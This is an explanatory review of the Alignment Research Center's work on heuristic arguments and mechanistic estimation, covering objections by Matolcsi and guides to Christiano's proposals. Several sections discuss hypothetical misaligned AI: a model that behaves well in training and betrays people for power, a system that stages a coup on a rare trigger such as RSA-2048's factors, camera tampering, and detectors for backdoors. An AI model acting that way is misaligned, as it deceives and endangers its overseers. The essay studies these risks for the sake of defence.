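Wu and colleagues proved two theorems for networks with a fixed number of layers. To reach a typical error of ε, sampling needs an amount of computation proportional to

n²/ε²,

because one run of the network takes about n² steps and it needs about 1/ε² runs. The first theorem establishes that the basic algorithm reaches the same accuracy with the same order of computation. By the second, a version that stores the cumulants more compactly needs only

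n/ε²,

which is faster by a factor of n, as long as the required error is small enough. The proofs cover polynomial functions in place of ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe they can extend them.

A theorem of this kind ignores constant factors, so it could be true but useless at realistic sizes. The team therefore tested networks with 256 neurons in each layer. They obtained the true averages by running each network about 17 billion times.

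With two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four, they beat it by a factor of about 10 to 100. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows with the Kth power of the number of layers. If so, doubling the depth could make the error 16 times larger when K = 4. The language models that ARC worries about have many more than four layers and, unlike the networks in these tests, are trained.

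The gain was in the number of arithmetic operations. In practice, minor operations that ARC had not optimised took up most of the running time, though the team thought more programming would fix this.

For ARC's purposes, the test on rare events matters more than the average. The team changed the last step of a network so that its average output was the probability of an unusual event, and gave the algorithm as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. For probabilities below about 1 in 5,700, guessing zero is more accurate than sampling that many runs. The algorithm was typically within 30% of the truth for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, and it was more accurate than every other method tested until the probabilities approached 1 in 57 million.

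The team also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger one with random weights. They did this by reducing the estimated difference between the two, without running either on sample inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. One likely reason is that the estimates are reliable only for random weights, and the small network's weights stop being random as it learns.

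*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimate after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder. The base case is also unfinished, because the method fails for narrow or very deep networks.

### Trained networks with a few hundred parameters

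ARC had already found that even small trained networks are hard to understand. In January 2026 it released AlgZoo, a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters that had learned simple tasks. In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) reported that the largest model ARC more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. ARC had not fully understood the next largest model it had spent a lot of effort on, which had 432 parameters.

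The 432-parameter model takes ten numbers, one at a time, and must output the position of the second largest. It has 16 neurons. Sixteen of its parameters connect the input to the neurons, 256 connect the neurons to one another, and 160 connect the neurons to the ten possible outputs.

For ARC, explaining such a model means estimating its accuracy from its parameters. The crudest estimate is 10%, because there are ten possible answers, and a better one has to account for what the model has learned. ARC considers a model fully understood if the surprise left in an explanation, measured in bits, is no greater than the amount of selection that went into training the model.

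Matching the accuracy of random sampling is an easier target, but Hilton wrote that ARC would consider even that a major breakthrough for the 432-parameter model. Current language models have billions of parameters. ARC's own AlgZoo is therefore the most useful measure of how far the programme still has to go. It also limits what we can conclude from the May result, which used much larger but untrained networks.

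By late 2025 ARC had made some progress between these two extremes, on networks that have one very wide hidden layer and change only their last set of weights during training.

### A contest with a surprising entry

In June 2026 ARC invited the public to improve on its algorithms. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) offered at least $100,000 in prizes for a contest that ARC ran with the company AIcrowd. Entrants had to write a program that takes the weights of a random MLP and estimates its average output within a fixed compute budget. They could use any method, and ARC encouraged them to get help from language models.

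ARC's earlier contests were mainly meant to teach people about a problem, such as eliciting latent knowledge, or covered questions less central to its work. This time entries could be scored, and entrants could work on the problem without first learning ARC's philosophy. ARC planned one prize for the best score and another for its favourite new idea. It also wanted to see how much language models could contribute, though it was unsure whether it would learn anything general from programs written mostly by AI.

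The organisers used deep networks, on which ARC's own method does badly. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* gives the following settings:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in each layer | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Operations allowed per network | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| Entries per team per day | 50 | 10 |

In both phases the budget is enough to run the network about 65,000 times, so an entrant has to beat roughly that many random samples. Phase 2 should suit cumulant propagation better, since the method's error depends on the ratio of depth to width, which is eight times smaller than in Phase 1. Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026. By then the prizes had grown to a total of more than $150,000, including $50,000 for Phase 1, according to *predicting a network without running* by the contestant jamesrahenry.

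One Phase 1 entry did well without using the structure of the networks. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, ran every network on the same fixed set of inputs, spread so evenly that they give the exact average of any polynomial up to the fifth degree. Faster matrix multiplication made it possible to use more inputs. On 50 public test networks, the entry's error was about 2.7 times lower than that of random sampling before adjustment and 4.2 times lower after it.

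Hilton and colleagues had predicted that the best possible algorithm would avoid sampling entirely. This entry doesn't refute that prediction, because better algorithms may exist. But it shows that at 32 layers an entrant could beat random sampling by a useful margin while treating the network as a black box. If entries like this kept winning, the contest would provide little evidence about whether mechanistic methods can work on deep networks.

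### Who did the work

At least 16 people, including Christiano, wrote or received credit for the work that ARC published between November 2025 and December 2026. Neyman, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, George Robinson, Michael Winer and Wilson Wu wrote *Competing with sampling*, and all six also worked on at least one of the two results from May 2026.

Other people also joined and left ARC. David Matolcsi had left by the time *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (Hilton, 2025) introduced his series of critical essays. Gabriel Wu was at OpenAI by December 2026. That month, *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reported a counterexample to a stronger version of the matching sampling principle. Three of the note's nine authors had not been credited on any of ARC's earlier work on the principle.

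The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helped fund ARC's work on wide random networks through its Alignment Project.

Much less research has come from outside ARC. The clearest example is *Wide neural networks as a baseline for the computational no-coincidence conjecture* (2025) by John Dunbar and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson. They showed that a wide random network gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs if its activation function averages zero, and proposed such networks as a new test case for ARC's conjecture. The paper extends the programme by adding a proof and a new setting. Parulekar and Liu's later test of Wu and Hilton's methods also extends it, as does the proof that a weaker version of the no-coincidence conjecture would imply stronger ones.

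Researchers outside ARC have independently used similar mathematics, though not all of them work on alignment. Wu and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Fischer and others with explaining how to apply cumulants to MLPs. Fischer and colleagues had already used the idea to train small networks to recognise handwritten digits, but they mostly stopped at second-order cumulants. ARC extended the method to any order and proved how the error behaves.

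ARC hopes to change this by giving separate pieces of the problem to specialists. For example, one academic could extend the result to transformers while another studies a system from physics. ARC considers this part of its research easy to divide up, but it has not yet found a way to do the same for real data, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, because outsiders would need too much background. It has also spent little time deciding what behaviour the estimates should reward, which its overview describes as the most neglected part of the plan.

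## What are the strongest objections to heuristic arguments, and how has ARC answered them?

The most detailed criticism of heuristic arguments comes from David Matolcsi, who worked on them at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed ARC's plan could work. ARC supported him in writing up his doubts as three essays, which Hilton recommended on ARC's website in May 2025. Matolcsi put the full plan's chance of success at about 0%, and reported that his former colleagues usually said 10% to 20%.

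### Facts with no explanation inside the network

The language model GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after "Barack", but nothing in its parameters explains why a man of that name became president. Matolcsi called such facts empirical regularities and argued that ARC would have to take them as given. But ARC would then need a reason not to take "the model behaves well when asked to" as given too, since doing so could make it miss the deception it is looking for.

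The problem is worse for systems that use tools, since their success depends partly on what a search engine returns. Many everyday explanations also rely on what somebody wants. Matolcsi expects to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and stocking the shelves is their job. If the explanation is only that a competent system wants the camera to show a diamond, it fits equally well whether the system guards the diamond or fakes the picture.

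Hilton first replied that the best case for the research did not depend on any one application. He wanted a formal theory of heuristic arguments that worked convincingly on neural networks, and expected it to be useful for something. Matolcsi answered that even this would run into empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, Hilton agreed that no realistic use could avoid them, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data. He still thought it was easier to work out explanations first.

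Christiano gave a bolder answer in 2026, saying that ARC now intends to explain everything about a purely computational system. A year earlier, ARC had expected to take some logical facts as given, such as the rule that a chess queen is worth nine pawns. He admitted that this was worrying, because ARC could then take "the model tells the truth" as given too. Under the new aim, ARC should be able to calculate from a chess program's structure how much losing the queen lowers its chances of winning, more accurately than it could by playing out games.

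That leaves facts about the outside world, which ARC would learn from data and then take as given, preferring simple ones. A model needs only a few parameters to store that "Obama" follows "Barack", but the fact that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should not select it.

In ARC's June 2026 overview, researcher Michael Winer gave another reason to treat the model and the world differently. Training has shaped the model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has shaped the world this way. Developers can therefore learn about the world from samples, as long as they don't use samples to judge the model.

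Suppose a developer knows that a model's inputs are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and that the model fails whenever an input is above 3, but doesn't know that the average input is 0. In 1,000 sample inputs, the developer can expect about 1.35 failures, and an estimate of the failure rate based on counting them will typically be off by 86%. If the developer instead estimates the average input from the sample and calculates the failure rate from that, the typical error is about 10%. This works only because the developer knows the shape of the distribution, and nobody knows the shape of the distribution of questions people ask a chatbot.

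ARC answered this objection by changing its plan. The line between what it must explain and what it can take as given is much clearer than in 2025, but Christiano conceded that the changes make the plan look a lot more ambitious. He has put off testing the part of the plan about real data until ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings.

### Deciding what to explain

In the 2025 plan, the search for an explanation had a fixed compute budget, and Matolcsi saw no rule for allocating it. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's law of gravity and never reach the part of the model that plans to deceive people. Restricting the search to what the model "understands" would avoid this, but Matolcsi doubted that the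 restriction made sense, especially for the tiny networks ARC was studying.

Hilton basically agreed that the task was daunting but still considered it a promising target. He said ARC's top priority should be to find and test concrete claims that the plan depended on.

By 2026 ARC had dropped the idea of choosing what to explain. It now wants a single explanation π of the whole model, built up during training, and a family of estimators

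G_m(X | π),

where m is the amount of computation available to estimate a quantity X. As in the Alignment Research Center's matching sampling principle, π would be roughly as large as the model, and the estimator would use extra computation to work out details that have no structure. It could answer any typical question about the model this way, though a very specific one might need some extra advice.

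Christiano accepted that ARC still has to choose which facts about the world to learn. He proposed that it learn whatever it needs to predict the model's performance in training, since this should include everything the model could have learned there. Matolcsi said he no longer followed the work closely enough to respond.

The new plan avoids the budgeting problem by requiring an exhaustive explanation, which may be harder to find. It also still needs access to training from the beginning. Matolcsi pointed out that a company might only want to refine a model it had trained years earlier. He thought ARC's position was that this could be fatal to the plan, and that ARC might have to ask the company to retrain the model from scratch.

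### Harmless novelty

Since 2022 Christiano had worried that anomaly detection would flag every new way of protecting the diamond. Matolcsi gave an example in his second essay, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, in which a robber sends nanobots to steal the diamond. The AI system builds its own nanobots to shoot them down, and the diamond falls back into place. Matolcsi could not see how to define "the usual reason" so that it included this defence but excluded tampering with the camera. He feared that even a new type of drill would set off false alarms, while his colleagues expected that only stranger events would.

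A looser definition has the opposite problem, because a betrayal might count as usual behavior. If a model always does whatever will gain it the most power, it behaves well in training and betrays people later for the same reason.

ARC's proposed solution relied on half-finished tampering looking inconsistent. If a system falsifies two cameras, and developers ask its predictor what would have happened if it had falsified only one, the predicted pictures will disagree. If an honest system does only half its work, the diamond may disappear, but both cameras will show that it is gone.

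Matolcsi called the idea clever but found several gaps. The test has to search subsets of the AI system's actions, and thirty actions have more than a billion subsets, although he expected a good search to cope with that. More seriously, the test would flag an honest system that defended both cameras against a robber trying to falsify them, because without half of the system's actions, one camera would be falsified and the other would not. ARC acknowledged this problem and had no solution. Matolcsi also couldn't see what heuristic arguments contributed to the test.

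ARC also worked on an easier version, in which a slow, trusted model defines the right answer and the method only has to notice when a fast model will give a different one. Matolcsi doubted this version was feasible too. A strong chess network often chooses the same move as a program that searches every possible continuation, but he could not imagine matching the network's internal steps to the program's.

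Hilton listed false alarms among the objections that weighed most on him. ARC hasn't answered this objection, but it has since made mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) an optional part of its plan. In June 2026 Winer wrote that MAD was "mostly on the back burner". He added, "I can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work". He didn't think anyone else at ARC could either, though many of his colleagues remained optimistic.

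Christiano has described how ordinary probability estimates could serve part of the purpose of anomaly detection. Developers could estimate how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. That probability should rise sharply when a model begins to take over, even though the estimator does not represent what the model is trying to do. This method fails if investigators would find no evidence of the takeover. ARC would then have to ask what causes people's observations. Anomaly detection was meant to answer that question, so ARC may have to return to that approach.

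### Probabilities too small to estimate

Low probability estimation is the application ARC has kept. Matolcsi (2025), in *Low Probability Estimation*, argued against it with one of Christiano's examples. In the example, an AI system behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, the hard-to-factor number from the work on debate, and then stages a coup. Someday people will have enough computing power to factor the number, and the system can easily check the factors.

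Before then, almost no realistic set of test inputs will contain the factors. A random 1,024-bit number has about a 1 in 10³⁰⁸ chance of being one of them. Even if an estimator detected this danger, the danger would add so little to the estimated risk that training to lower the estimate would probably leave the plan for a coup unchanged.

Less extreme cases are also difficult. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unkind and extremely unnecessary, and each property appears in two of every 10,000 prompts. As with the three conditions in ARC's own example, multiplying the rates greatly underestimates the probability of misbehavior if the properties tend to occur together. Here any such correlation comes from the people writing the prompts, so the model's parameters may not reveal it.

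While Matolcsi was at ARC, ARC answered that its estimates only had to be as good as the model's own knowledge. He spent a year trying to understand what this meant and failed. He thought that if it meant finding the probability that a scheming model itself assigns to seeing its signal, ARC again faced the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

Hilton also said that one of the objections that worried him most was that tiny estimates could be "lost in the noise". He offered no fix, but said Christiano still thought the problem could be solved. Christiano's replies in 2026 dealt mainly with explanations. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton described the team's move from language models to theoretical work on simpler networks with random parameters. The team later obtained estimates for events as rare as one in several million. This is progress, but it doesn't address a trigger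 chosen so that nobody can include it in a test.

### Abilities that training did not produce

Nate Soares of MIRI had raised a different objection in July 2022, when ARC's main project was eliciting latent knowledge. He expected a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its alignment does not. Humans went through something similar when they began accumulating knowledge in their culture rather than genes. If an AI system also gained most of its abilities outside training, developers might not be able to correct it quickly by training it on examples of its bad behaviour.

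Soares also thought that a reporter trained alongside the system would stop understanding it. He compared this to scanning the brains of mammals as they evolved. A researcher might learn to decode what the animals see, then find that the same tools help little once one species starts to think about abstract mathematics. A reporter that did keep up would need powerful abilities, and developers would have to keep it honest too.

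Christiano replied that this was too vague to help. He listed four ways a system might gain abilities outside ordinary training: it might search internally for good strategies, some patterns of thought might spread inside it because they are good at gaining influence, it might work out how to think better, or it might invent new algorithms. He considered some of these real problems but none fatal. He thought that aligning an internal search was much like aligning the training process itself, and that an already aligned system would try to stay aligned when it changed how it thought.

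Another participant objected that Christiano assumed stating a problem concretely is never the hard part. Christiano answered that he was asking only for examples of how a particular approach would fail. He said that existing approaches failed for more basic reasons, and that he had not seen a group of failures that a sharp left turn would explain.

Soares's first point still applies to ARC's newer plan. The matching sampling principle is supposed to hold for every kind of network, including one that learns while it runs. But ARC plans to build its explanations by recording structure as training adds it, and it isn't obvious how this would capture what the network learns after training.

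### What the model should do

When Christiano announced his return to ARC in August 2026, a reader objected that even a complete explanation of a model would not show whether it was aligned. Judging whether an employee did what a manager wanted requires knowing why the manager made the request, whether the manager was mistaken and whether circumstances had changed. None of these facts are in the employee's brain, and the reader argued that the equivalent facts are not in a model's parameters.

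Christiano divided the problem into stages in his replies to other readers. ARC is working on computations, where it can define exactly what it is asking about. It would then move on to events people can observe, which are still fairly easy to define. The hardest stage is referring to something nobody can define directly, such as the presence of a diamond. ARC might refer to it indirectly, as whatever normally causes certain observations. Christiano said his ideas about this were far from complete.

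Winer's overview calls this the most neglected part of the plan. His preferred approach is an AI system that helps its users stay safe and learn, and leaves hard questions to their future judgement. Developers would have to reward it for improving the world without rewarding it for persuading users that the world had improved. He thought ARC's tools could probably train such a system if they worked at all, but did not expect to be able to test this for years.

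It is true that an explanation can't supply a goal. But this objection is weaker against ARC's narrower aim of preventing catastrophes, because people can agree that a coup is bad without agreeing on everything an assistant should do.

### The December counterexample

In December 2026, Hilton and colleagues reported that a stronger version of the matching sampling principle was very likely false. The principle requires a mechanistic estimator to do at least as well as random sampling. The stronger version requires that some mechanistic estimator always do strictly better, and ARC measured the difference with "cumulative squared error".

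With n random samples, the expected squared error is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the output. Adding up the errors for budgets of one sample, two samples, three and so on gives

σ²(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …).

This sum grows slowly but without limit. If σ² is 1, it is about 7.5 after 1,000 terms and 14.4 after a million. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite total, which requires its error to shrink slightly faster than sampling error does. The improvement is small, equivalent to a logarithmic speedup.

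ARC wanted this result because it has no formal definition of "mechanistic". If mechanistic estimators always beat sampling in this way, researchers looking for them could search for any estimator that did so. AI systems are much better at working towards a purely formal target like this. ARC had already found estimators that met this target for several problems.

After about six months of work, as ARC was about to release its paper, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample and proved that it worked. ARC and OpenAI were collaborating directly on the problem. ARC verified the counterexample in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The proof refutes a version of the conjecture stated in terms of how often an estimator looks up random data. Extending the proof to ordinary computation may require a standard kind of assumption that certain problems are hard to compute.

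The matching sampling principle still stands because its requirement is weaker. An estimator with an error of exactly σ²/n satisfies it, even though the errors sum to infinity. ARC studied the counterexample closely enough to be confident that it doesn't refute the principle, and called it only a small negative update on the overall research plan.

The counterexample is a bigger problem for a claim Christiano made in August. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) wrote that ARC believed mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method on every problem. That claim is very close to the conjecture that failed four months later.

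ARC has also lost its most promising candidate for a simple formal test of whether an estimator is "mechanistic". That test was already flawed, because methods that run a network on evenly spread inputs often beat sampling in the same way without being mechanistic. Whether an estimator counts as mechanistic therefore still depends on ARC's judgement, which makes the principle harder to refute than the conjecture was.

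ARC researchers and visitors had spent about a person-year on the conjecture. Hilton and colleagues called this a strategic mistake even given what they knew at the time, because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure to prepare for AI systems that are even better at technical problems.

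### Two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano presented the plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. He argued that when a simulation of billiard balls or a search program gives a surprising result, people have eventually understood why in essentially every case. Matolcsi was less sure, and his most worrying example was the Hadamard conjecture. The conjecture is that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but nobody at ARC could find a simple argument for it.

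Christiano's second bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found and reliably explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Training now finds far more complicated ones, and ARC hopes that a similar process can find their explanations. Christiano put the odds of this at "less than 50-50". The result on random networks doesn't settle the question, since Hilton described those networks as only part of the base case.

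Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend the method to models trained on real data, and answer questions that cannot be answered by sampling. He thought the work was worth pursuing partly because he estimated a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Counting smaller benefits as well, he thought ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

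He also saw a significant chance that, if the plan is going to fail, ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months (by February to August 2027). The small trained networks in AlgZoo are an early test, and Christiano said explaining them would be a huge milestone. He is prepared to abandon any method that does not scale as well as training itself. Winer wrote in June that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

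## Did other people's explanations keep the ideas alive?

Christiano published most of his proposals as blog posts, and many readers found them hard to follow. Other people wrote guides that organized the ideas, filled gaps and sometimes led Christiano to correct himself. At least one of these writers hoped a clearer account would help technical people join the work.

### Guides to amplification

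Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, summarised iterated amplification in early 2018 with one running example and a few lines of pseudocode. That March, habryka recommended her summary to readers of the forum LessWrong as "very understandable and quite compelling" (*Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*, 2018).

Alex Zhu's guide, *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, answers objections one at a time. Zhu had been very confused by the proposal and went back to Christiano many times, but early drafts still contained serious errors, which Christiano asked Zhu to correct. The guide came out on 1 July 2018 and has drawn 74 comments, according to LessWrong's *Research Agendas*. The Alignment Forum's sequence of Christiano's own posts followed that autumn. The sequence put the posts in a reading order and separated the intuitions from the scheme, but newcomers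 still had to work through Christiano's prose.

Chi Nguyen found the sequence difficult. Nguyen also thought that Cotra's summary and a video by Robert Miles left out the details, and that Zhu's answers did not show how the parts fitted together. Nguyen, who had no background in computer science or AI safety, spent about four weeks in the summer of 2019 writing a fuller account and published it unrevised a year later as *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*.

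Nguyen's account states when the loop is worth running. If amplification raises a system's ability X by a, and distillation then loses d, one round takes the system to

X + a − d,

so a has to be larger than d. If a is 5 and d is 3, ten rounds add 20 units of ability. If the two numbers are the other way round, ten rounds take 20 away.

Evan Hubinger's comparison of 11 proposals, also from 2020, is more exact about one version of the scheme. Hubinger called training a model to imitate the amplified team "imitative amplification", and added a separate step in which the team inspects the model whenever its imitation target changes. This let readers ask separately whether the imitation would go wrong and whether the inspection would catch it.

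Even so, Nanda called amplification "notoriously hard" to explain well in *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, a draft overview of the field, and gave it more space than most other topics. Nanda referred readers to Hubinger for further proposals, and later abandoned the draft with only part of it published.

### Where a guide changed the proposal

Christiano reviewed the first third to half of Nguyen's account, and Nguyen printed his comments word for word. The clearest change concerns corrigibility, a system's tendency to accept correction. Nguyen had reported Christiano's view, from April 2018, that a corrigible system must also be aligned. Christiano replied that he didn't really think this was true, "though I may well have said it".

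He replaced the claim with an argument that starts from an aligned system. If its user wants it to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction, it will try to be. If corrigibility is easy for such a system, it will probably succeed, and that seems to be enough for a good outcome. The argument does not show that a corrigible system must be aligned, so developers could not use corrigibility as a test for alignment.

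In another comment, Christiano connected amplification to his 2014 proposal, saying that maximising the overseer's approval was his preferred way to do distillation. An overseer's limits matter little in distillation, because the new model is supposed to be weaker than the team overseeing it.

Nguyen had also written that the scheme should prevent catastrophic mistakes, and Christiano replied that it was meant to prevent only intentional catastrophes. These corrections are useful evidence of what he believed, but he did not get to the second half of the document.

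### From a definition to a benchmark

Erik Jenner, who was not affiliated with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), also wrote an explanation of mechanistic anomaly detection. Christiano's own post, published by ARC, came with a warning that it was "not a polished product" and not meant for many people to understand. Jenner's *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024) started instead from interpretability. Someone who fully understood a network could tell when it had decided to turn on its developers. Anomaly detection is meant to detect the same change without anyone having to understand the network.

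Jenner, Viktor Rehnberg and Oliver Daniels then proposed 12 projects in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*. They left the search for a definition of "reasons" to ARC and described a task that any machine learning researcher could set up:

1. Take a trained network and a set of trusted inputs on which it behaves normally.
2. Collect other inputs, some of which make it produce its output in an unusual way.
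3. Build a detector without knowing which of those inputs are which.
4. Score the detector against the answers, which the designers of the test have kept.

This is a real change to the proposal, because a detector can score well without explaining anything. EleutherAI's early detectors seem to have worked partly by recognising the names Alice and Bob. Jenner and the other two accepted that such tests might be poor stand-ins for realistic cases, and suggested using many different tests and attacking the detectors.

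### ARC's unwritten plans

David Matolcsi noticed soon after joining ARC that it had never written down many of the questions it was working on. He volunteered to do it, but repeatedly found that he "couldn't fully pass a Turing test", meaning he couldn't present the plans in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood them most fully. He kept waiting to understand the plans better, which never happened, and he wrote his essays only after leaving ARC.

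Matolcsi thought his unfulfilled offer was a big part of why ARC had said so little publicly about its overall plan, and he apologised for it. He may have been too hard on himself, since any researcher at ARC could have written an overview. And if a full-time colleague could not restate the plan after a year, the plan itself was probably part of the difficulty.

ARC had released one overview while Matolcsi was still there, Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024). It includes a diagram with the goal of aligned AI at the top and arrows leading to it from smaller problems, so readers can see which problem each publication addresses. The overview also lists seven open subproblems, such as how to measure the quality of an explanation and how to stop the choice of explanation from biasing an estimate.

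Michael Winer's June 2026 overview instead describes a procedure that starts with recording structure during training and ends with lowering the estimated risk of catastrophe. Winer warned that Hilton's and Matolcsi's accounts both predate much of what ARC now considers central.

The two overviews differ on some important points. In 2024, Hilton expected that explaining every part of a model would be too hard, and listed choosing what to explain as an open problem. ARC has since dropped that problem, so a newcomer who relied on the 2024 overview in 2026 could have spent months on it. Hilton also called anomaly detection the most promising way to tell one internal cause from another, while Winer marked it as optional.

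Winer is also more open about what is missing. He told readers of the Alignment Research Center overview that it would not give them a complete sense of what "mechanistic" means. He extended the rule against generalising from samples so that it also covers a network's parts. If two neurons rise and fall together on 100 inputs, an estimator may not use that to infer that they generally do. He also described splitting a network into pieces that can't conspire. Neurons acting together can produce a planned deception that no single neuron could, so the pieces have to be independent as well as simple.

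### Did the guides bring in researchers?

If explanation caused uptake, the proposals that other people explained most should also have attracted the most work.

| Proposal | Explanations by other people | Research by other people |
|---|---|---|
| Approval direction | Short passages in guides to amplification | Google DeepMind's experiments, 2025 |
| Iterated amplification | Cotra, Zhu, Hubinger, Nguyen and others, 2018 to 2020 | Ought was already studying it in 2018 |
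| Reliability and security amplification | Zhu's guide | None found |
| Universality | Summaries by Rohin Shah, a response by Hubinger and a later long explanation | No clear successor to the formal definition |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Jenner, 2024 | Experiments from 2023 |

Amplification fits the claim, but Christiano also wrote more about it than about most of his other ideas, which could explain both the guides and the research. The other rows fit badly. Approval direction had no guide of its own, yet Google DeepMind tested it ten years later. Zhu's guide presents reliability and security amplification as approaches Christiano considered important for keeping a team of copies aligned, but nobody seems to have built on either.

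Teaching an idea did not guarantee research on it either. BlueDot Impact recorded Beth Barnes's account of imitative generalisation for its AI safety course, but the last known work on that idea dates from 2022.

The dates also weaken the claim. Redwood Research and EleutherAI had both released relevant experiments in 2023, before Jenner's introduction, and Jenner's group cited them as existing work. One of EleutherAI's authors commented on the group's draft. In this case, the introduction came out of a small community that was already doing the research.

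No researchers seem to have said in a paper that they first came to one of the proposals through a guide. When Johnston and colleagues tested anomaly detectors in 2025, they cited Christiano's 2022 post and not Jenner's introduction. But EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, which credits two of the same researchers, thanks Jenner for "fruitful discussion, ideas, and code". Jenner clearly helped, but at least as much through conversation and software as through the written introduction. Missing citations are weak evidence that a guide had no influence, since researchers may learn an idea from a summary and then cite the original.

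A more distant group took up the problem in 2026. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, credit it to Christiano and Xu. Their method shifts a network's parameters slightly, many times over, and records how the network's error changes on different inputs. In its basic form, the score for a new input x is the average, over trusted inputs z, of

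Corr(ℓ(z), ℓ(x)),

where ℓ is the error on an input and the error on x is measured against the network's own answer. Suppose the network labels a picture "aeroplane" because it shows wings. Shifts that make the network worse at recognising trusted aeroplanes should then make it worse at this one. If it gave the label because someone had planted a checkerboard pattern as a trigger, the two errors should move together less closely.

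The method averaged 0.93 on a standard rating of backdoor defences for image models, against 0.83 for the next best. On language models it separated triggered inputs from normal ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98, even when an attacker had disguised the activations. It measures how well trusted cases account for a new output, which is closer to Christiano's question than checking how unusual the activations look. But Keenan and colleagues note that work aimed at this specific problem is still rare. Jenner's group had said much the same two years earlier, so the introduction did not draw many researchers to the problem.

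People may also choose to explain ideas because they already look promising. Zhu described Christiano's agenda as one of the most exciting approaches to AI safety, and Nguyen picked it partly because many people considered it the most complete. Jenner was already running experiments on anomaly detection when the introduction came out.

The guides probably helped spread the vocabulary. Christiano and colleagues called their 2018 method "Iterated Amplification", while Cotra's title was "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". Deep Cogito later used the longer name for its training method. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) also uses it, and treats the loop as a possible way to create much more powerful systems quickly. Both uses are mainly about capability, and neither shows that anyone had read Cotra.

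*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) includes a conversation in which a user asked DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow about good approaches to AGI safety. Sparrow recommended amplification, quoting an online article. Asked whether repeating the procedure would make it slower and slower, Sparrow replied that each new AI is better than the last and so takes less time to build. It missed the actual reason, which is that distillation produces a fast model in every round.

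Researchers may instead have taken up these ideas because it became possible to test them. The MONA experiments on approval direction needed language models that could carry out the tasks, and researchers could test anomaly detection once they could easily plant odd behaviour in a model. But testability can't fully explain the uptake, since reliability amplification lapsed even after models became capable enough to test it.

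*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) is by a visitor who had earlier learned about eliciting latent knowledge, which made sense to them as philosophy but was hard to turn into experiments on existing models. In 2025 the visitor spent two weeks at ARC on small problems suited to a background in statistical physics. They praised Eric Neyman's post on the matching sampling principle, but the trip began with Winer, who met them at a workshop and later suggested it over dinner. A good explanation, an invitation and a problem of the right size all played a part, and we can't separate their effects from this one case. But understanding the earlier problem had not been enough for the visitor to find a way to work on it.
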